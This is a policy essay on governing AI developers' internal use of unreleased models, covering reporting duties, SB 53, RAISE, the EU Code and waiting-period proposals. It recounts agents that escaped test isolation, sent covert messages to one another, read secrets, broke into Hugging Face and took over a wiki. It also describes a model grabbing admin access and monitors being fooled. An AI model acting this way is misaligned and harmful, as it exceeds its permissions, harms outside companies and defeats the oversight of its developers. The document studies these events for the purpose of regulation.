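Unmet need is a weaker explanation for why the surviving exemptions are so broad. It supports exempting tests that have no equivalent on the market, which the EU condition already allows. It doesn't support deleting that condition, unless laboratories must keep making ordinary tests to stay ready for an emergency. That is possible, but the Commission did no impact assessment that might have tested it. In the United States, laboratories sued even though the FDA had offered some discretion for unmet needs. Judge Jordan's ruling did not depend on need, and his reading of the statute would have protected a redundant or inaccurate test just as well as one that no company would make.

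## Whether the risks of an internal tool stay inside the organisation

An exemption can meet a real need and still cover tools that endanger people outside the organisation. People who argue for exempting in-house tools usually assume that the maker is already accountable to anyone its tool might hurt, so a regulator would have little to add. For example, a hospital owes its patients a duty of care, and an AI developer has duties to its employees.

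The assumption that an internal tool's risks stay inside the organisation can fail in three ways. The tool may leave, for instance if a hospital gives its software to another hospital or a thief copies a model. The tool may stay inside while its effects reach outsiders. Or the organisation may use the tool to build something else and release that. The conditions on the medical exemptions are strictest about the tool leaving, as the bans on transfer show.

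### Patients and distance

A hospital's in-house tool stays within the hospital, but staff use it on patients, who are not part of the organisation. The hospital is still accountable to those patients, because it can trace them through its records and may be liable if it injures them. The assumption that an internal tool's risks stay inside the organisation holds fairly well for a risk score used on one intensive-care ward.

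The claim that an internal tool's risks stay inside the organisation holds less well as the number of patients grows. A laboratory can keep its analyser on site and test samples sent from across a country, as Theranos did, and a fault in its test can then affect as many people as a fault in a popular commercial kit. Suppose a test gives one patient in a hundred a wrong result. A hospital laboratory that runs it 500 times a year misleads about five people, and their doctors work nearby and may notice that the results don't fit. A national laboratory that runs it 500,000 times a year misleads about 5,000 people, whose doctors may each see only one or two odd results. The national laboratory has far more data in which to find the pattern, but it has to look for it.

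Where a tool runs is therefore a poor guide to how many people it can harm. It is an even poorer guide for AI agents, because they can act on other people's computers without anyone sending them a sample, as a laboratory test requires.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that only OpenAI staff could use. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, played a smaller part. In an update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the research model.

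OpenAI was measuring how well the models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran many copies of them as agents, each with its own task, and did not allow them to access the internet. The agents got around that restriction, shared what they learned with one another, and looked outside the company for ways to pass the test.

The first warning came two months earlier, on 12 May, when agents left unauthorised messages for one another during a training run. One agent reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed the weaknesses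 it knew about, and let testing resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know the agents were coordinating, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

The agents regained internet access on 8 July and entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, after an internal alert, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. It disclosed its role on 21 July.

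The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform. The agents also entered the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and OpenAI found that they had used four accounts on four outside services. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged to the company's security monitoring.

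OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on its products, but its agents harmed companies that had never agreed to take part in its tests. By OpenAI's account, the agents acted from its own infrastructure and the model never left it, so a ban on transferring the model, like the ban on transferring in-house medical devices, would not have prevented the harm.

Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, for an independent review that covered only 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings in May and June, though it is unflattering enough that OpenAI probably did not invent it.

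Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI briefing*. By September it had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems. Meta has said its models also hacked real-world systems during testing before release. Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that there were three such companies.

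### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI never did that with the model that led the intrusion. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* also cites the Act's exclusion for pre-market testing.

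Recital 115 of the Act, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), gives some support to the other side. It refers to serious incidents that "the development or use of the model" causes, which makes little sense if harm during development never counts. But the recital concerns providers of systemic-risk models, and it cannot extend the article to a model that the Act doesn't cover.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The simplest basis for a duty to report is that GPT-5.6 Sol's agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, and if the copying was serious enough, OpenAI had to report it regardless of the status of the research model that was also involved. If OpenAI had tested only the research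 model, this argument would not have applied, although Hugging Face would have suffered most of the same damage.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident anyway. It has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Code's commitments on incidents and risk assessment apply before release. But the Code is voluntary, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, after the intrusion. The AI Office later judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient, so it sent formal requests.

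Two other cases suggest that the threshold for reporting is also unclear. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident that came to light later, and that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI did file one about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and a duty to report does little if the developer doesn't know what its agents are doing.

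American law was no clearer. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. Theft of code and credentials can be costly without injuring anybody, and LawAI doubts that the Hugging Face breach clearly qualified.

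### Why it matters that this was a test

OpenAI reduced the models' tendency to refuse and did not apply the safeguards it gives customers, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Before the incident, it already monitored the reasoning of a significant majority of its internal coding agents, but not during these evaluations. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 in some conditions. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

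The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a developer's everyday agents attack outsiders. A regulator that multiplied the July events by the number of coding agents in use would greatly overestimate the number of attacks.

The incident is also relevant to everyday internal use. The agents sent their first unauthorised messages during training in May, so the behaviour did not depend on this particular test. They were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer, and everyday research also involves difficult tasks and automatic checks. An agent in daily use can reach real systems more easily, because staff have already connected it to some of them. The day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion, it reported that it had temporarily paused access to a different, internally deployed model after that model circumvented its controls in similar but less severe ways.

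The San Diego team first ran its sepsis model silently, so nurses did not see the output and a bad prediction could not change anyone's treatment. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on health AI, suggests that technical checks unrelated to a clinical purpose may remain within the development phase. An AI agent is harder to test silently than a medical model, because testing what it can do requires letting it act. Isolation from the internet is meant to make those actions harmless, but it failed in July.

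Legislators have nevertheless proposed to treat testing separately. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would require developers to report certain severe events only if they occur outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill was drafted before the intrusion became public. Excluding contained tests is sensible, since a good test is supposed to provoke bad behaviour, but there is no obvious reason to extend the exclusion to a test that has reached another company's servers.

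### METR's assessment of everyday use

The best outside evidence on ordinary internal use is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly resistant to the company's countermeasures.

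The terms of access affect how far one can rely on this. A company could leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the release of its private information. The companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the report, which gave METR more independence than some of its earlier agreements. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

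Companies could withdraw without this being disclosed, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. The Belgian medicines agency, by contrast, chose its eight hospitals at random. Companies that can withdraw or redact will mostly do so when the news is bad, so the worrying half of METR's conclusion, which remained after their review, is fairly solid. The reassuring half depends more on METR's judgement that nothing important was missing. METR states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. It had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about this, and it volunteered most of what critics would want to know about the terms, but outsiders can't check its statement.

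The terms also make the report less useful to a regulator, who would want to know which of the four companies supervised its models worst. The assessment ended in mid-March, two months before OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so even a perfect assessment from March would be of little use for judging the risk in December.

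METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a direct test of supervision. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, and a model generally has to plan in text that a monitor can read. METR therefore thought that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. This is decent evidence that supervision at one company, if switched on, would have stopped most attempts at the time.

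### Models that help to build their successors

An internal model can also affect the public through the models that a developer builds with it. Developers do use their models this way. OpenAI, for example, makes heavy use of research agents. METR found that agents did significant engineering work at AI companies. Where progress was easy to check, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they did much worse at work that needed strategic judgement.

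A defect could pass from one model to the next without anyone intending it. For example, an internal model might write the automatic checks that reward its successor during training. If one check accepts an answer obtained by cheating, training teaches the successor to cheat. People may not find the faulty check among thousands of good ones, and the internal model that wrote it may never leave the company.

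OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes part of this mechanism. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the model's conduct in July. The rewards came from flawed training tasks, and OpenAI does not trace those flaws to an earlier model. The episode is good evidence that bad behaviour learned in training can persist in later use, but not that one model passed it to another.

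Models can also affect one another without any training. Axios reports that on 19 July a second internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, found material left in OpenAI's systems by earlier agents that had also misbehaved, and used it to give itself administrator access.

A successor must still pass the developer's release tests, and meet any legal duties that begin at release, before it reaches the public. These checks would probably catch a defect that makes the new model obviously worse, but they might miss a habit that appears only on very long or impossible tasks, since testers may not try enough of them. Release tests also cannot help if the successor stays internal too. Nor can they help if the internal model's main effect is to bring the next release forward by several months, because the problem is then that everyone else has less time to prepare, which is not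 a defect that tests can find.

Hospitals can have a weak version of the same problem. If nurses act on a high risk score and the patient recovers, the record shows a good outcome. A model retrained on such records may learn to underestimate the risk for similar patients. The hospital can correct for this if it recorded which patients the old score flagged. The harm is also limited to that hospital's patients, whereas a frontier developer's next model may have hundreds of millions of users.

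### Whether existing law already covers outside harm

Developers can reply that general law already protects outsiders, so internal models don't need special rules. A company can sue if someone carelessly damages its systems, and breaking into computers is a crime. Both rules apply even if the developer never put the model on the market.

This reply has some force, because people have already used these laws. Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and fifteen states had already told it to preserve documents. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that expects similar legal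 action has a good reason to isolate its next test properly.

Computer-crime law is hard to apply to this case, though. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says the same acts would be a series of crimes if a person had done them. But hacking offences generally require that someone acted knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI says no human directed the agents. A prosecutor might argue that staff who ignored the June alert were reckless, but recklessness may not be enough under the relevant statute.

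A negligence claim is more promising, because the injured company needs to show only that the developer was careless and that this caused its loss. The missed warnings would help. The company would still have to show how much care a reasonable developer takes with such a test, and there is little established practice to point to. It may also prefer not to sue. The same commentary notes that Hugging Face did not publicly seek to hold OpenAI responsible and instead worked with it on the repairs.

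Liability also depends on the victim knowing who caused the harm. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, but the company responsible did not identify itself until 21 July, after finding the evidence in its own records. A smaller victim might never have noticed the intrusion. According to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny, the AI Office's scientific advisers worry that many such incidents go unreported. A duty to report would make lawsuits easier to bring, so reporting and liability are better seen as complements than as alternatives.

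Existing law can address harm that an internal model causes through a later model, because someone injured by a released model can sue over that model without proving that an internal predecessor introduced the defect. Liability is much less useful against a very large loss, which could exceed what the developer can pay, or against a general acceleration of AI development, which injures nobody in particular and so gives no one a claim.

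## What AI developers owe for internal use, and what has been proposed

A lawsuit can address an internal model only after the model has hurt somebody. Three sets of rules apply to developers before then: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. All three address internal use mainly by requiring developers to assess it and write about it. Since the summer of 2026, people inside and outside AI companies have proposed stricter rules, up to a ban on using unreleased models for AI research.

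### What the rules require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it to resemble SB 53 more closely, and the rewritten act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, a company that doesn't sign the voluntary Code must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE | EU Code of Practice |
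|---|---|---|---|
| Account of risks from internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Same | Part of a detailed report, due when the model reaches the market |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |

SB 53's main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model it uses internally gets around the company's oversight. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes over a billion dollars of damage. The developer must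 also review its risk assessments before extensive internal use, review the framework every year, and publish any material change to it within 30 days.

The public can read the framework but not the assessments of internal models. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public too, but according to a California Assembly analysis, amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. It also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, which helps explain why lawyers doubted that the Hugging Face breach qualified.

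SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on what the company has found. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and legislators dropped contractors from it. A product engineer who notices an internal agent misbehaving would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

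RAISE has nearly the same text, but Kwon and Casper note that it has no whistleblower provisions. Another difference is that large developers must register with an office in New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew the registration every two years.

The EU Code covers more on paper. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that its definition of "use" includes the developer's own use, and that developers must assess a model's ability to automate AI research. Developers must also guard against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. The Code's duties on risk assessment and incidents apply before release, but its detailed Model Report is due only when the developer places the model on the market. That report must describe how the developer has used the model,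 including to build or test other models. For a model like Anthropic's Model 2, the AI Office would normally receive a general safety framework that covers the model and reports of any serious incidents, but it would not receive an account of what that particular model can do.

### Fixed checks on changing systems

Unclear scope is one of three gaps that Kwon and Casper found in these rules. Another is that the checks happen at fixed points while internal systems keep changing. A company can retrain an internal model every day, whereas it has reasons to keep each version of a model it sells stable, because customers build on it.

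They give the example of a system that a developer assesses in January. In February, staff fine-tune it daily, give it new tools and build it into more of their work. By March it may be much more capable than the version the developer assessed. Both state laws let the developer write its own criteria for when a modified model needs a new disclosure, so it can treat each small change as immaterial. The next quarterly summary then describes a model that is still changing.

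The EU Code does somewhat better, because more computing power or access to new tools can trigger a fresh assessment at any time. The developer must still decide whether it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety argument no longer holds.

In 2026, a quarterly summary from OpenAI covering April to June could easily have reached the state only after the break-in at Hugging Face. It might also have omitted the agents' unauthorised messages in May, because the leaders of OpenAI's security response had not heard of them. Monthly summaries would have helped only if the right people had been told about the messages.

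Kwon and Casper suggest tying new assessments to events instead, such as a dangerous test result, a new high-stakes use or a pattern of worrying behaviour. That seems better than shortening the interval, and the May messages would have been a natural trigger. They acknowledge that a company might train a model to do well on whichever test triggers an assessment, and that regulators would have to keep updating the list of triggers.

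### Regulators who cannot know what to ask for

The remaining gap is information. A regulator normally determines whether its rules cover an activity before demanding documents. With an internal model, the facts needed to determine this, such as the computing power used in training and what staff do with the model, are mostly in the developer's documents. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, for example, the Department of Energy could request a developer's materials, but it would first need to know which developers to ask.

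This circularity is a bigger problem for finding models than for finding companies. Frontier developers are few and publicly known, and a regulator could use RAISE's register to find any it had missed. But the register doesn't list a developer's internal models, and a regulator can't ask for the test results of a model it has never heard of.

Developers now disclose more voluntarily than they did when Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed Model 2, and OpenAI published figures on its research agents. A regulator can use those disclosures to ask better questions, but it still depends on companies choosing to publish them. The quarterly summaries are mandatory, but Kwon and Casper note that the summaries need not contain the underlying test data and that neither state law includes a way to verify them.

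Kwon and Casper consider having developers submit test data and methods confidentially, letting regulators inspect logs, and fining companies in proportion to revenue. A regulator could also block a developer's new products until it complied with its internal duties. Blocking releases would give a regulator some leverage over most companies, but less over one that earns its money by using an unreleased model. All of these measures require people who can understand the data, and governments have few such people.

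### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen writers, examines how California is implementing SB 53. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and on government bodies to verify the companies' claims. A year after the law passed, the report still treats several basic choices as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents.

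California has made more progress on disclosure than on verification. Ziosi and her co-writers conclude that the state needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models, fuller information on serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI takes over AI research entirely. They still defend the law as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules. The writers know the field well, but not all of them are outsiders. Since working on the report, one has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

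Friedrich (2026), in *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*, announced in July that a scientific council had placed its first two AI advisers in California's state government. They work at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the internal-use summaries, and the Department of Technology, which must recommend updates to the law's definitions. Two advisers are a start, but hardly enough to examine every large developer's summaries in depth.

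Outsiders can't yet judge the quality of the summaries. From 2027 the emergency office must publish an anonymised annual report on critical incidents, but SB 53 requires no similar report on internal-use summaries. Unless the office chooses to describe them in general terms, the public may never learn whether companies typically argue their case seriously or just offer a page of reassurance.

### What a useful internal-use report would contain

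The state laws leave the content of an internal-use report almost entirely to the developer. In April 2026, Maheshwari and colleagues wrote a single template meant to meet California, New York and EU requirements. Developers use it to assess whether a model, or a person with access to it, has the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm. It covers sabotage of AI research, direct misuse such as a large cyberattack, and theft of the model's weights.

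For misbehaviour by the model itself, evidence on means would include its scores on software and research tasks, how much it contributes to real research at the company, and whether it can plan something without revealing the plan in its written reasoning. Evidence on motive would come from "honeypot" tests, which offer the model an apparently unobserved chance to misbehave, and from records of cheating and other bad behaviour in ordinary use. As evidence on opportunity, the developer would list what the model does, which systems it can change, how staff monitor it, and how the safeguards perform when testers try to defeat them.

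The section on insiders would cover how much more harm an employee could do with the internal model than with a public one, how the company vets staff, and how many people have each level of access. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend sending this section to regulators as a confidential annex, because a public account of the defences would help anyone trying to get past them. The section on the model's own behaviour would be safer to summarise in public.

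If a company used a coding agent that could edit training code, a weak report would state only that the company had assessed the agent and found the risk low. A better one would state how many runs included an attempt to get around a restriction, whether monitors caught each attempt, and what would have happened if they had not. A regulator could then ask for the logs of particular runs.

Much of the template reflects what leading developers already publish. Anthropic's risk reports cover many of the items on misbehaviour, so the template is probably feasible, though its items on insiders go beyond normal practice. The template also calls for a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model. That would close much of the gap between quarterly checks, provided developers do not interpret "substantially" too narrowly.

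Evidence about the model's motives is likely to be the weakest part of any such report. Honeypot tests are informative only if the model doesn't recognise them, and a low number of observed incidents may mean either that the model behaves well or that nobody looked carefully. For a model with as much opportunity to do harm as Mythos Preview, a report would rely mainly on the model's capabilities, its apparent motives and how well it is monitored.

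The template also excludes accidental failures, such as a model writing incorrect code because a task is too hard for it. This makes the report easier to write, but it leaves out the most common kind of failure in the history of medical AI, including the failures of sepsis scores. Accidental failures matter in AI development too, because a model that unintentionally writes a faulty training check can still cause its successor to learn to cheat.

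### What developers have promised

SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks but sets no minimum standard for them, so a developer's legal duties depend heavily on its own promises. Maheshwari and colleagues cite several promises that cover internal use. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 has a threshold for models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Google DeepMind describes extra safeguards for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to withstand both malicious insiders and models with bad aims of their own.

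These are sensible commitments, but a developer can change its framework if it publishes and explains the change. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that companies can revise their commitments at will. The group wants the government to set a minimum standard that could not be revised to give the public less protection.

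Developers have promised more since the summer's incidents. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed a commitment by the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, to use independent evaluators for powerful models, and asked the government to write such voluntary steps into law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily, including a short wait before it uses a new model for its own AI research.

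Competition gives companies a reason to break such promises. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin argues that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Even a company that sincerely restrains itself may stop once a rival pulls ahead, so a company that wants restraint has good reason to ask for a law.

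### Disclosing how AI builds AI

The least restrictive proposals would only require developers to tell the government how much of their research AI is doing. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported in October on one such framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's August blueprint details how disclosure could work.

The blueprint would apply to a developer that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would apply whether or not the developer releases the model, because the blueprint defines deployment to include internal use. The group admits that computing power is an imperfect measure, since more efficient methods may let developers match today's best models with less of it. It wants the regulator to review the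 threshold regularly and eventually replace it with one based on capabilities.

Each developer would file confidential figures every quarter and report any material change in how far it had automated its research within four business days. This schedule is copied from the one American listed companies follow when reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The main figures would be ones an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of AI output that a human reviews. Estimates of how many researchers the AI is equivalent to would only supplement these figures.

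The filings would also have to show whether human oversight is effective, for instance whether a supervisor can step in before the AI's work enters the research, and whether the work arrives slowly enough for anyone to check it. The government could send examiners if a filing looked wrong. It would penalise knowingly false statements, but not a truthful report of something alarming.

Companies can object that these filings would reveal their research strategy, since a rival would learn a lot from a quarterly breakdown of how a developer uses its computing power. The blueprint calls for storing the filings securely, exempting trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests, and requiring public summaries only on safety and oversight. Those protections would prevent most lawful disclosure, but not hacks or leaks by careless officials. The risk seems acceptable if the filings report only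 broad shares of computing power, but harder to accept if regulators start collecting developers' methods.

Measurement may be a bigger difficulty. People intervened in many of the longer tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed. One company might call such work autonomous with occasional help while another might call it assisted, so their figures would look very different. The blueprint leaves these definitions to later rulemaking, but the usefulness of the disclosures will largely depend on them.

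### Evaluation before internal use

A stricter proposal, made by Apollo Research in 2025, would have developers test a model before and during internal use. They would test for dangerous capabilities and for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people supervising it. A written policy would state which staff and which other AI systems may use the model, and for what. A dedicated team would run this work from day to day, and an oversight board would supervise it.

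Test results would trigger a response, and the company would decide what that response should be. A board appointed by the company could have helped at OpenAI, where one team had seen warning signs that another had not, if both teams had been required to report to it. But the board would have to resist pressure from the company's deadlines, and outsiders would have little way to check whether it did.

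In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other organisations and individuals called for more scrutiny of models before their deployment "both internally and externally". They want audits to be mandatory and independent. The group's August blueprint proposes that government teams test the models and examine safety practices, much as Federal Reserve examiners permanently supervise the largest banks. One set of examinations would check whether the developer follows its framework, and another would check whether the framework is good enough.

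Under the blueprint, senior officials could also halt development, internal use or release for 72 hours in an emergency. To extend the halt, they would have to go to court, which would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The power is strong but has fairly tight limits, though a judge would have to assess highly technical evidence very quickly.

A serious problem with all of this is that reliable evaluation methods do not yet exist for some of the most important risks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's federal proposal, reports early signs that AI is accelerating AI development. A critique of the proposal from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that its most important requirements depend on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not exist yet. The institute expects creating them to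 take years. A mandatory evaluation could therefore delay useful research without showing whether the model is safe, and a pass might make people overconfident.

Evaluations can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one, so a rule that requires more testing should also set a standard for containing the tests.

### A waiting period

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a simpler rule, a minimum period in which a developer may only test a new model, whatever the tests show. Legislators would set the period at ten days at first and might raise it to 90, because some problems, such as those that arise when many agents work together, take longer to appear.

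The wait would apply to checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model at different stages of training. A developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint calculated from its exact weights, and could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait ended. If the wait were ten days and the developer filed one checkpoint on 1 March and a better one on 8 March, staff could start using the first for other work on 11 March and the second on 18 March. Training could continue during the wait, because further training of the same weights does not count as internal use.

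This handles Kwon and Casper's example of a model that changes every day, because any retraining alters the hash and starts a new wait. Internal use would therefore run at least ten days behind training. The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and a minimum capability level would exempt harmless models. The auditor could release one named checkpoint early in an emergency, for example to counter another model that was already causing damage.

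An auditor can use a hash to prove that a model on the company's servers is the one it filed, but would need usage records or a tip from an employee to find a model the company never filed. A developer could get around the rule by claiming that a new model is only slightly better than the last one. annawang would penalise a developer whose claim later turned out to be wrong, but has not settled the penalty. A developer could also label useful work as safety testing. For example, a model could spend its ten days writing test software, which is safety work but may also be useful to the company for much else.

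Amodei's version is longer but narrower. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for internal AI research, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) quotes guidance in the EU Code that evaluators should have at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most risks. By that measure, both Anthropic's commitment and annawang's starting point look too short for a full evaluation, while 60 days would leave some room to act on the results.

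Developers may worry that the proposed wait would slow research, but critics of the proposal worry more that it would hardly slow anything. Gould and Bostock tested the wait in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The exact numbers depend on a speculative forecasting model, but the reasoning is sound. If the old model is nearly as good, a short wait won't burden developers or slow progress much. It would still give testers time to find problems, which may be the better reason to have it.

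elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare waits with a cap on the share of computing power that a company spends on making models more capable. They tentatively find the cap as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, since a cap would slow research immediately and a wait would have more effect over time.

Foreign competition is a harder objection, because an American law would not make Chinese developers wait. Amodei himself rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If waiting delays American developers by about four months, they stay ahead only if their lead is longer than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that the lead limits what America can do alone. But he thinks that making the risk very small would take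 many years of slowdown, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. His argument depends on China being willing to negotiate. If China were determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

### Only released models for AI research

In *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026), Brinton argued that companies should do internal research only with models they have released publicly. This is the most restrictive of the four proposals, because it would prevent developers from using their best unreleased models for research, the work they most want them for. Brinton was responding to the gap between the models that Anthropic's staff could use and those its customers could use. The gap averaged about five points on the capability index in METR's chart from late February to late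 September.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) combines this idea with Amodei's wait. He proposes that a developer could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days, which would give outsiders time to find faults that the company had missed. Regulators would get the same outside signals about research models as they get about products on sale.

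Release would be the trigger, and the developer would decide when to release. Anybody could see which models were on sale, but checking that researchers used nothing else would require the same access to company records as checking compliance with a waiting period. The law would also have to define release. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to a small group of outside customers, not to the general public. A developer could also price a model so high that almost nobody would buy it, so a workable rule might need to set a minimum number of users.

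The danger of Brinton's rule is that developers would release models too early in order to use them. Maheshwari and colleagues report that Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general sale because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Under the rule, Anthropic would have had to either make that ability public or do its research without the model's help. A cautious company would do without the model, but one that was behind its rivals might release it.

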